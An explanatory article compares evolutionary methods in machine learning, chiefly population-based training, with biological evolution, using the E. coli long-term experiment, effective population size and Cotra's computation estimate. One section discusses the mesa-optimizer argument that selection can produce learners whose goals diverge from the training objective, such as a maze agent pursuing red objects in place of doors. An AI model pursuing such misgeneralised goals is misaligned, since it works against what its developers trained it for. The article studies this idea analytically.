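# How the scale of evolutionary methods in machine learning compares with biological evolution

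## Inner loops, outer loops and the claim about evolved goals

Evolutionary methods in machine learning are search procedures that copy natural selection. They keep a population of models, score each one, discard the worst, make altered copies of the best, and repeat. The models are usually neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers use these methods to choose training settings, design networks, and sometimes find the weights.

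Natural selection favoured reproduction, but the animals it produced generally pursue food, sex and status instead, which led to offspring often enough in the past. Where circumstances have changed, these pursuits no longer reliably aid reproduction. People use contraception, and those with plenty to eat still crave sugar. Could a machine-learning method that selects models for high scores likewise produce models that pursue something else? That depends partly on scale, meaning how many models the method tries and for how many rounds. It also depends on what the method copies from parent to offspring and how much each model learns by itself.

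### Learning inside selection

An animal's behaviour is shaped both by evolution and by what the animal learns in its lifetime. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of place cells, neurons that tend to fire only when an animal is in a particular place. The tendency to form these cells is innate, but the animal has to learn what they represent in each environment.

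The *outer loop* is the process that scores whole learners or models, keeps some and varies them. Natural selection is the biological example. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a machine example, in which many networks train side by side and, from time to time, an altered copy of a network that is doing better replaces one that is doing badly. The *inner loop* is the learning that one model or animal does between two rounds of selection, such as a rat learning its way around a new burrow or a network training by gradient descent between one copying and the next.

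Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the list of current weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and α sets the length of the step.

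The step length α, or learning rate, is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that controls training rather than a weight that training produces. The number of layers in a network is another. Gradient descent doesn't normally adjust hyperparameters, so somebody has to choose them, and a bad choice can ruin the training run.

*Fitness* is the quantity the outer loop selects on. In nature it is inclusive fitness, which combines a trait's effects on its bearer's reproduction and on that of the bearer's kin. In machine learning it is a score that the programmer picks, such as accuracy on examples that the network did not train on. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses one definition for both. If a type makes up a share q of the population before selection and a share q′ afterwards, its relative fitness is w = q′/q. A type that grows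 from 10% of the population to 12% therefore has a relative fitness of 1.2. The programmer's score and w need not be proportional, because some methods select by rank alone, so a model that beats its neighbour narrowly gains as much as one that beats it easily.

The *heritable description* is whatever passes from parent to offspring. For an animal it is the genome. For a model it may be a list of hyperparameters, an architecture (the plan of the network's parts and connections), a recipe for mixing existing models, or a full set of trained weights. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) compared several arrangements in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, using a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. Fitness was the total reward over ten episodes with different targets. In the "Darwinian" arrangement, the networks inherited mutated weights and did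 no learning. In the "Baldwinian" arrangement, each network learned by gradient descent during an episode, but the experimenters reset it to its inherited weights before the next. Its offspring received only those starting weights and the hyperparameters. In the "Lamarckian" arrangement, the learned weights carried over from episode to episode and then to the offspring.

Animals are mostly Baldwinian in this sense, because what a parent learned is lost when it dies, except for what humans pass on through culture. Population-based training is close to Lamarckian, because the copy keeps the trained weights and only the hyperparameters mutate.

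It can be hard to tell which arrangement a method uses. The preprint *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* combines selection among networks with gradient training, and two reviewers for the journal eLife described its inheritance differently. One thought the method passed on the best parent's trained weights with random noise added, and asked how much selection contributed beyond a chain of short training runs. The other thought it selected on the starting weights. This difference affects what a count of generations shows. If offspring inherit trained weights, a lineage can improve through gradient descent alone, so many generations are weak evidence of much selection.

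Learning affects selection even when offspring inherit none of what was learned. Frank illustrates this with a simplified version of a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each genotype is a string of 20 bits. One target string counts as success and every other string gets the same low score, so selection can't favor strings that are closer to the target. A random string has about one chance in a million of matching it (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). When individuals can learn, each one flips bits at random during its life and has more offspring if it hits the target. Strings that start closer to the target succeed more often, so fitness rises steadily with closeness. Offspring still inherit the original string rather than the discovered answer, so evolution produces good starting points for learning.

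### Reward, fitness and divergence

*Internal reward* is the signal that learning in the inner loop works to increase, and it may differ from fitness. For example, the pleasure of a sweet taste trains a child to seek out sugar, whether or not sugar helps the child eventually have more descendants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) brought the distinction between internal reward and fitness into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

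Population-based training allows the same split, because the score that decides which networks get copied need not be the quantity that gradient descent improves. Jaderberg and colleagues say only that the two ought to be correlated. In their toy example, the two diverge widely. A model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, both starting at 0.9. Its true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when both are zero. Training has no access to that formula, so it maximizes a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), where h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. When h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, training drives a to zero but leaves b at 0.9. The stand-in reaches its maximum of 1.2, while the true score stalls at 1.2 − 0.81, or 0.39.

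*Divergence* is the gap between fitness and the goals that selected learners pursue. Contraception is the usual biological example, since it lets people have sex without offspring, even though the desire for sex evolved because it led to offspring. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the doors, or it might navigate just as competently to the red objects. This agent comes from ordinary training, but an outer loop that kept the agents that reached the most red doors could not distinguish the two goals either.

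Divergence therefore requires more than a mismatch between two formulas. In the example with a and b, the programmer created the mismatch, and a model with two numbers has no goals. The claim about evolution is that selection itself produced learners whose goals differ from fitness.

### Where the claim comes from

The biological half of the claim comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argued that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection acts over many generations by retaining mechanisms that worked, and those mechanisms then produce behaviour. It cannot adjust an animal's behaviour to a particular situation. Some of the mechanisms do seek goals, but these are immediate goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". Tooby and Cosmides were sure that no psychological mechanism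 represents maximum fitness as its goal, and they thought it probably impossible to build such a goal into any computational system.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. A researcher who assumes people are fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what salt preference people have evolved, if any, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding salt in the Pleistocene.

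In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued against researchers in biology who explained behaviour by its contribution to current fitness. They said that present conditions cannot explain an organism's design, because the selection that produced it is over. In their view, behaviour is adaptive today only to the extent that today resembles the past, or by coincidence. They thought the opposing view confused two levels. Feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking, so people mistake the "goal" of the process for the goal of the animal.

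Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site *Read the Sequences*, passed the idea on to readers interested in AI, using chocolate as an example. Human taste buds are adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now live in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

Hubinger and colleagues gave the claim its standard form in AI safety. They call a trained model a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches internally for options that score well on some objective of its own, and they call the process that produced it the *base optimizer*. In their example, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. Humans generally do not care how common their genes are in the population, and the decision not to have children may be an example of the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selects for. They warn in a footnote that the analogy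 will not survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and rest their case on other arguments.

In their scheme, the base optimizer in machine learning is usually gradient descent, which takes the place of evolution. Critics reject that comparison. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and training to what a person learns in a lifetime. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that evolution acts on learners that start afresh at birth and lose nearly all they have learned when they die. At two brain updates a second, which Pope considers a conservative guess, twenty years of life come to about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution. Developers do not ordinarily train AI systems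 this way.

Ordinary training has no population, because gradient descent repeatedly revises a single set of weights, without parents, offspring or competitors. Frank calls the common version of gradient descent a "quasi-population method" because each step averages the slope over a batch of examples, but no models compete within the batch. Two nested loops don't guarantee a population either. Model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly, trains on each task in an inner loop, discards the resulting weights, and then adjusts its single set of starting weights by gradient descent.

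Methods that keep a population and let each member learn are the closest machine counterpart to evolution. If any existing technique could repeat what happened to animals by the same route, it would be one of these. Scale therefore matters to the claim, because a method with the right structure may still run too few models for too few generations to have much effect.

Researchers use "inner" and "outer" inconsistently. Byrnes's "outer algorithm" is typically gradient descent, and his "inner" algorithm is the trained model. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), the inner loop runs within a single episode of a task and the outer loop improves it over many episodes. Hubinger and colleagues would call a process that tunes gradient descent a *meta-optimizer*, one layer above the base optimizer, and they set it aside as a separate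 subject. Under the definitions given above, gradient descent on a member of a population always belongs to the inner loop.

### Counting populations, generations and evaluations

Comparing a herd of animals with a rack of computers requires units that mean the same thing in both.

The *population* is the number of members that exist at one time and compete for places. Models that the method has already discarded do not count. An evolution strategy samples random variations around one central point and moves that point towards the better samples, so its population is the number of samples in one round.

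A *generation* is one step from parent to offspring along a line of descent. When a method replaces the whole population at once, every member has the same number of ancestors, so generations are easy to count. Many methods instead replace members one at a time, as most animal populations do, so lines of descent differ in length. It is then more convenient to count *turnovers*. One turnover is as many births as the population has members. Fernando and colleagues used both kinds of method. In population-based training, a birth happens when a copy of one network replaces another, not when a network continues training.

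The *evaluation budget* is the total number of fitness measurements in a run. One measurement may involve a lot of activity. In the cheetah experiment, for example, each evaluation consisted of ten episodes. Nobody measures fitness in nature, so the nearest equivalent to an evaluation is one organism's life.

Suppose a run begins with 10 models and scores them all. It then produces 50 offspring one at a time, scores each one once and uses it to replace an existing member. Fifty births in a population of 10 make 5 turnovers. The evaluation budget is 60, the first 10 plus one for each birth. The number of generations, counted along the longest line of descent, could be anywhere from 1, if one of the original models was the parent of all 50 offspring, to 50, if each newborn was the child of the one before. If the run had instead replaced all 10 models at once, five times, every line would be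 exactly 5 generations long. Scoring all 10 current members again after each turnover would raise the evaluation budget to 110 without changing the births or the lines of descent.

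## Population sizes, generations and trials in biological evolution

Biologists can count generations reliably only in experiments they run themselves. The best such record comes from twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* that Richard Lenski started in 1988 and other researchers still maintain. For the human line and for animals as a whole, they estimate the number of generations from genomes, fossils and some guesswork. These estimates are uncertain by a factor of about two for the human line and by several powers of ten for animals.

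### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Each flask in the long-term evolution experiment holds 10 millilitres of weak glucose solution. Once a day a researcher moves 1% of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the cells multiply until the glucose runs out. The population doubles each generation, so growing back a hundredfold takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64, generations a day. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) reports a final density of about 5×10⁷ cells per millilitre, or 5×10⁸ cells per flask.

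The experiment has moved between universities several times. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reported that it restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations, and that the laboratory froze samples at 82,500 that November. At the usual pace and without interruptions, it would reach about 85,000 generations by December 2026. Two populations have lagged behind the others because the researchers had to restart them from older frozen samples after contamination. In August 2024, when the rest reached 80,000 generations, one was 2,500 behind and the other 500.

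The figure of 5×10⁸ cells is for the ancestral strain. The cells have since evolved to be larger, so the same glucose feeds fewer of them, and Barrick gives a figure of about 3×10⁸ for a typical flask. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* gives a range of 3 to 5×10⁷ per millilitre, which agrees with both figures. One population is much denser because some of its cells can also feed on citrate, which was in the liquid from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Those cells reach about 2×10⁸ per millilitre, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*.

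The daily transfer picks cells at random. Selection acts during the growth that follows, when cells that start dividing sooner or divide faster leave more descendants before the glucose runs out. To measure fitness, researchers grow evolved and ancestral cells in the same flask and take the ratio of their growth rates. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reported that a typical population's fitness had risen by about 70% over 50,000 generations, which means its cells doubled about 1.7 times for each doubling of the ancestor. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, but the curve that fits the data best has no upper limit.

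### How long a flask takes to try every single-letter change

The supply of variation depends on the mutation rate as well as the number of cells. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) measured the rate by sequencing 19 genomes from the flasks and counting changes that leave the encoded protein the same. Selection has little effect on such changes, so they accumulate at about the rate they arise. The result was 8.9×10⁻¹¹ point mutations (single-letter changes) per letter per generation, or 0.00041 per generation across the genome of 4.6 million letters.

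Suppose, in round numbers, that a flask adds 5×10⁸ new cells a day and each has a 0.0005 chance of carrying a new point mutation, which makes 250,000 mutations a day. A genome of 5 million letters, each of which can change into any of three others, allows 15 million single-letter changes. After 60 days, or about 400 generations, the flask has produced as many mutations as there are possible single-letter changes.

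The measured values give 67 days instead. Given the statistical uncertainty in the mutation rate, the range is about 43 to 150 days. A flask of only 3×10⁸ cells would need about 112 days.

In two months, each change occurs once on average, but mutations are random, so by then some changes have occurred several times and about 37% have not occurred at all. The last few would take nearly three years. Some kinds of change are also rarer than others. Wielgoss and colleagues found that a C–G pair of letters was 14.5 times as likely to become T–A as an A–T pair was to become G–C.

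Averaged over the day's growth, only about one new mutant in 25 leaves any descendant in the next flask, if the mutation doesn't affect growth. Half of the day's new cells appear in the last doubling, and each of those has a 1% chance of reaching the next flask. Requiring every change to reach the next flask once, on average, lengthens the two months to about four years. Useful mutations are still plentiful. The rate Izutsu and colleagues used in their simulations, 1.7 beneficial mutations per million genomes copied, implies about 850 new ones a day in a flask of the ancestral strain.

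With the same round numbers, one flask would need about 5 billion years to produce a particular pair of single-letter changes in the same cell division. Such pairs evolve when one change spreads through many cells before the other occurs. The first change spreads easily if it is useful, but may take very long if it isn't.

Evolving the ability to eat citrate appears to have required a particular combination of mutations. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* reports that one of twelve populations evolved it in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, and that none of the others had done so by August 2024. Lenski rules out a shortage of mutations, since each population had tested billions. The cells needed a rearrangement that placed a transporter gene next to a different genetic switch, plus certain other mutations to grow well on citrate. Billions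 of trials were enough to test each single step many times, but they did not guarantee the combination.

### Why effective population size is so small

About 8 billion people are alive today, yet geneticists estimate the effective population size of humans at 10,000 to 20,000. Effective size is the size of an idealised population, constant in number and mating at random, that would show as much genetic drift as the real one. Drift is genetic change caused by chance differences in who reproduces. It is stronger in small populations, where it can outweigh weak selection.

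The usual method works backwards from genetic diversity. In the idealised population, two copies of a stretch of DNA drawn at random trace back to a common ancestor 2Nₑ generations ago on average, where Nₑ is the effective size. Mutations have accumulated since then along both lines of descent, at a rate μ per letter per generation. The share of letters at which the two copies differ, π, should therefore be 2 × 2Nₑ × μ, and

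Nₑ = π / 4μ.

*A phylogenetic estimate of canine retrotransposition rates based on genome assembly comparisons* gives human figures for comparison, with π between 0.0005 and 0.001 for most populations and μ at 1.3×10⁻⁸. Those inputs give an effective population size of about 9,600 to 19,200. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, quote about 20,000 for humans. Using the same method on 120 species, they found a median of 61,000 for mammals and a high of 88.3 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*.

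The gap between 20,000 and 8 billion arises partly because the method averages over a long period. With an effective size of 20,000, two copies of a human gene typically trace back to a common ancestor 40,000 generations ago, or about a million years. The population growth since farming began covers only about 1% of that period, so it has had little time to affect genetic diversity.

When a population's size fluctuates, its effective size follows the harmonic mean (the inverse of the average of 1/N over the generations), which also gives small populations far more weight than large ones. Nine generations of a million and one of a thousand have an ordinary average of about 900,000 but a harmonic mean of about 9,900. By the same rule, the effective size of the population in each *E. coli* flask is in the low tens of millions, well below its count at the end of each day, because every day begins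 with only 1% of the cells. Harsher dilution reduces effective size further. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* describes another experiment, in which a daily dilution of 100,000-fold left effective sizes between 42,500 and 92,800.

Unequal breeding lowers the figure again. If 10 males father all the young of 990 females, the 1,000 animals have an effective size of about 40, since half of every newborn's genes come from one of those 10. Selection on one part of the genome also lowers the effective size for nearby DNA. When a useful mutation spreads, the DNA around it spreads too and displaces other versions. In *E. coli* flasks, the cells do not exchange DNA, so the whole genome spreads with the mutation.

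Census size is therefore a poor guide to effective size. Lewin and Eyre-Walker estimated census sizes for 50 species by multiplying geographic range by population density, and found that a tenfold larger census size went with an effective size only 1.23 times as large. On this trend, a species with a million times as many members as another would have an effective size only about 3.5 times as large. The census estimates are rough, which may make the relationship look somewhat weaker than it is.

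### Generations on the human line

The human and chimpanzee lines are traditionally said to have split roughly 7 million years ago, or 280,000 generations at 25 years each. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, dated the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, or 220,000 to 250,000 generations. Fossils don't settle which date is right. *Sahelanthropus*, the oldest candidate for the human line, is 6 to 7 million years old, but *Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla* noted a dispute over whether it lived before or after the split.

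The generation time matters about as much as the date. Twenty-five years is a convention, and other writers use different figures. Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* likens 75,000 bacterial generations to 1.5 million years of human ancestry, which assumes 20 years per generation. Dates of 5.5 to 7 million years and generation times of 20 to 30 years give between 180,000 and 350,000 generations. The *E. coli* in the flasks have gone through about a third as many generations as the middle of that range in under 38 years.

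The calculation for single-letter changes gives a very different result for humans. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so 9 billion such changes are possible, and a child inherits two copies with about 78 new mutations between them. If only 20,000 children were born in each generation, the species would need about 5,800 generations, or 144,000 years, to produce as many mutations as there are possible changes. Actual births exceeded the effective population size, so the actual time was shorter. Among the 8 billion people alive today, each change that an embryo can survive has arisen as a new mutation about 70 times on average.

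The number of generations since the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago, is very uncertain. Most of the ancestors were small and probably short-lived, and nobody knows their average generation time. An average of one year would give 600 million generations, five years would give 120 million, and one month would give about 7 billion. In each case, well under 1% of the generations came after the split from chimpanzees. The *E. coli* in the flasks would take about 250,000 years to reach 600 million generations at their present pace.

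### Cotra's estimate of the computation in evolution

The scale of evolution can also be measured in computation, a measure that developers use for machine learning too. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. One of her reference points is the total computation that nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer).

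The estimate has only a few steps:

1. Neurons appeared about 6×10⁸ years ago. That is about 2×10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds down to 10¹⁶.
2. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, are alive at any moment. Cotra takes 10²¹.
3. One nematode species that biologists have studied closely has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. Cotra assumes that a nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP per second.
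4. All the nematodes together then perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
5. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Larger brains hardly change the total. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 7 billion people perform about 7×10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode in a population of 10²¹. Today's nematodes, which are not human ancestors, stand in for whatever small animals were alive at the time, in every branch of the evolutionary tree, not only the one that led to people. They also belong to many separate species, so they are not one population whose members all compete for the same places.

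Cotra did not investigate these inputs thoroughly and expected that others could improve them. The range for nematode numbers alone makes the total vary between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴². She also thought the total might be too low, because it leaves out evolution before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. But she expected engineers to need less computation than evolution did. Population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, which may be many more than a search needs, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability.

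Cotra's forecast gives only 10% weight to the hypothesis that training will need about this much computation. The hypothesis serves mainly as a generous upper bound. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough with 2020 methods.

### The environment and the luck of having evolved

Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that rerunning evolution would require simulating a world for the neurons to respond to, just as a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere could not say how much computation this would add. Minecraft runs on about 5×10¹¹ FLOP per second, which is trivial compared with 10²⁵, but simulating a planet with a detailed atmosphere might take more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

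The forecaster Misha Yagudin replied that Cotra may not have meant a literal simulation of evolution, and that simulating the environment might take no more computation than simulating the neurons. Yagudin argued that an extra 10% would fall within the estimate's margin of error, whereas a factor of 10 would be a mistake and a factor of 10¹⁰ a disaster. The objection about the environment counts against 10⁴¹ as an estimate of the computation needed to run evolution again, but not as an estimate of the computation nervous systems performed, because they did not have to compute the real environment.

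In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, made little progress, and turned to energy instead. They took the sunlight that reaches the Earth and converted it into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body. Their draft gives upper bounds of 6×10⁴⁰ and 2×10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

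These bounds are hard to reconcile with Cotra's other numbers. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on about 20 watts gets 5×10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, 600 million years of sunlight would power more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Bounds near 10⁴⁰ FLOP must therefore count only a tiny fraction of the sunlight or assume a much less efficient brain. Until someone explains the difference, these bounds are weak grounds for revising the estimate.

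Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. Evolution's success on Earth doesn't establish this, although many people think it makes it obvious. Anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a thousand. At that rate, a success would take 10⁴⁴ FLOP on average, and life on Earth would look the same as it does now.

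The *E. coli* flasks show the same effect on a small scale. Someone who saw only the citrate-eating population would conclude that the ability takes 31,000 generations to evolve. The other eleven populations had not evolved it by generation 80,000, so the single success took about 900,000 generations across all twelve populations, almost thirty times as many.

One reply is that octopuses and crows evolved large brains and flexible learning separately from the human line, and people would exist to ask the question even if those animals had not. This suggests that such abilities are not extremely unlikely to evolve once neurons exist. Neither animal evolved human intelligence, though, so these cases don't show how lucky the final steps to it were.

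Cotra's evidence from machine learning also avoids the problem. Trained models had already used a tiny fraction of evolution's computation to make substantial progress on recognising objects and controlling movement, abilities that animals were under strong pressure to evolve. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP, less than evolution performed in one second on Cotra's figures. If training needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. This makes it less likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP is too low for AI training, however lucky the human line was.

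### Lives, computation and selection

If each life counts as one evaluation, the figures above also give rough totals for the number of evaluations. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a figure of about 100 billion for the number of people who have ever lived. Including earlier members of the human line probably wouldn't change the order of magnitude.

| | Alive at one time | Generations along one line | Lives in total |
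|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* experiment to November 2025 | 3–5×10⁸ in a typical full flask, twelve flasks | 82,500 | about 5×10¹³ |
| Human line since the split from chimpanzees | 8×10⁹ today, effective size 10,000–20,000 | 180,000–350,000 | about 10¹¹ |
| Animals since the first neurons | about 10²¹ | 10⁸–10¹⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

The last total assumes that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each lived for between a month and a year. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The bacterial total, from twelve small flasks, is much more certain and is about 500 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

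Neither the number of lives nor the number of FLOP measures how much selection took place. Cotra's total counts what neurons do during an animal's life, which belongs mostly to the inner loop. If every worm had twice as many neurons, the total would double without any extra births or deaths. If worms reproduced entirely at random, the total would still be 10⁴¹, although no selection had occurred. Bacteria have no neurons, so they add nothing to the total, yet selection in the flasks raised their growth rate by 70%.

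The number of lives is a closer measure of the number of trials, because selection works through births and deaths, but many deaths have nothing to do with fitness. The daily transfer in the *E. coli* experiment, for example, discards 99% of the cells at random. The effect of selection depends on how much an organism's traits change its chance of leaving offspring, and on how often that difference has time to compound.

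Izutsu and colleagues tested part of this by growing 48 new populations in test tubes for 150 days, all to the same final size but with different daily dilutions. Populations diluted 100-fold produced only about 13% more new cells a day than those diluted 8-fold and lost a larger share of their useful mutations at each transfer, but they began adapting earlier and gained more fitness. A 100-fold dilution allows more than six doublings before the next transfer, compared with three for an 8-fold dilution, so faster-growing cells have longer to outgrow the others.

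## Population-based training

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues developed at DeepMind, adjusts networks' hyperparameters during training. Researchers still use it for robots, simulated worlds and language models. It typically uses between 8 and 80 networks and runs for at most a few hundred rounds, a far smaller scale than that of natural selection.

### The algorithm

Before 2017, researchers mostly searched for hyperparameters in one of two ways. They trained many networks side by side with different settings and kept the best, which spent most of the computing time on poor settings. Or they trained networks one after another and adjusted the settings each time, which was slow. Population-based training starts like the side-by-side search, with random weights and varied settings. Each network then repeats four steps until training ends:

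1. The network trains by gradient descent for a while, using its own hyperparameters.
2. The program measures the network's fitness. On Atari video games this was the average reward over the last ten episodes. In translation it was BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.
3. If the network is doing badly compared with the others, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit".
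4. The program alters the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes from the copied weights. This is the "explore" step.

The rule for what counts as "doing badly" varies. On Atari, a network in the bottom 20% copied a random member of the top 20%. In translation, each network copied another, chosen at random, only if a statistical test favoured the other. The networks need not train in sync, and no central program directs them. Each one only needs access to the others' latest scores, weights and settings.

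The outer loop changed between one and four settings in each experiment. For StarCraft II it changed only the learning rate. For translation it changed the learning rate and three dropout rates, which control how often training switches off random parts of the network. For image generation it changed two learning rates, one for the network that made images and one for the network trained to tell them from real ones. On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and similar tasks, it changed the learning rate, the strength of a bonus for varied actions, and the number of time steps used for each update. One of the three Atari settings was the weight on an intrinsic reward, so the outer loop could change part of the agent's internal reward. It later changed the internal reward more fully in agents that played Capture the Flag.

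Because the settings can change during a run, the method finds a schedule instead of a single best value. In machine translation, the learning rate rose a thousandfold near the start and then fell gradually, much like the schedule experts had tuned by hand.

### What a copy inherits

A copy keeps its parent's trained weights, so it starts with what its ancestors learned. Each translation network trained for 400,000 steps, with a chance of copying every 2,000 steps. A copy made at the last opportunity would finish with about 400,000 steps of training, counting its ancestors' steps. If copies started with untrained weights, as newborn animals start without their parents' memories, the same copy would finish with 2,000 steps.

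The toy example with two numbers, a and b, shows why this helps. Jaderberg and colleagues ran two models, one set to reduce a and the other to reduce b. A model that kept its first settings would get stuck with only one of the numbers at zero. Every four steps, the weaker model copied the stronger one's numbers and slightly changed its own settings. A line of descent could then reduce a under one setting and b under another, and the models reached the best possible score of 1.2. Most of the gain came from copying the numbers, with little from changing the settings.

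Jaderberg and colleagues also tested the inheritance of weights and settings separately on four DeepMind Lab levels, using 20 networks. The full method, which copies both, scored highest on three levels, and copying only the weights scored highest on the fourth. Copying only the settings did worse than no copying on three of the four. On one maze level, the full method scored 96.1, against 82.2 with no copying, 81.5 with only the settings copied and 74.2 with only the weights copied. The best settings for a network probably depend on how far it has trained, so settings copied from a more advanced network may not suit one that is behind.

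### Rounds and evaluations in 2017

The populations had 40 networks for DeepMind Lab, 80 for Atari, 30 for StarCraft II, 32 for translation and 45 for image generation. The number of rounds is the length of training divided by the interval between chances to copy another network. The translation networks trained for 400,000 steps with a chance to copy every 2,000, which gives 200 rounds, and scoring all 32 networks once a round makes about 6,400 evaluations. The image generators trained for a million steps with a chance every 5,000, which also gives 200 rounds, or about 9,000 evaluations. The Atari networks trained for 250 million steps with a chance every 1 to 10 million, which gives 25 to 250 rounds and 2,000 to 20,000 evaluations.

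Each round replaces only part of the population. If 9 of the 45 image generators copy a better one each round, the population turns over once every five rounds, or about 40 times in the whole run. The longest possible line of descent has 200 generations, a number the *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks reach in a month. Scores and learning rates had almost stopped changing by the second half of the run.

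Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for the image generators and for one set of Atari networks. In both, all the networks remaining at the end descended from one original network. The researchers attribute this to selection for whichever network is currently ahead, but genetic drift could produce the same result in a population this small. Even if the rankings were random, replacing 9 of 45 networks each round would leave descendants of only one original network after roughly 150 rounds on average.

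In the 2017 experiments, population-based training raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on DeepMind Lab and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, compared with training the same number of networks without copying. In translation, it slightly beat a carefully tuned baseline, with a BLEU score of 22.65 against 22.30.

### Why populations stay small

Jaderberg and colleagues tested four population sizes on Atari. These are the average final scores of the best network, over three runs of each size:

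| Game | 10 networks | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,511 | 2,454 | 2,752 | 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 4,110 | 4,202 | 4,481 | 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,509 | 5,714 | 8,124 | 9,001 |
| Enduro | 1,958 | 2,213 | 2,228 | 2,292 |

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" reports that 10 or fewer networks give unreliable results, that 20 to 40 are enough for consistent gains, and that returns diminish beyond that. With 10 networks, the method did worse on Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man than 10 networks trained separately. The networks in a small population soon become close relatives, so the population can settle on a poor solution with no better network left to copy. The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker, because going from 40 to 80 networks on Gravitar raised the score by 905, more than twice the gain from 10 to 40, although scores varied a lot between runs.

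The main reason to stop at a few dozen networks is the computation required, because each one is a full training run. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports that one run on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, took about 4 days on one core of a TPU, Google's AI chip. Fifty networks therefore took about 200 core-days, and a population of 20,000, the upper estimate of the effective size of the human population, would take about 80,000. When there are only a few settings to tune, a few dozen networks can try a good range of values, and a researcher with more computers may gain more by training a larger network than by adding more networks.

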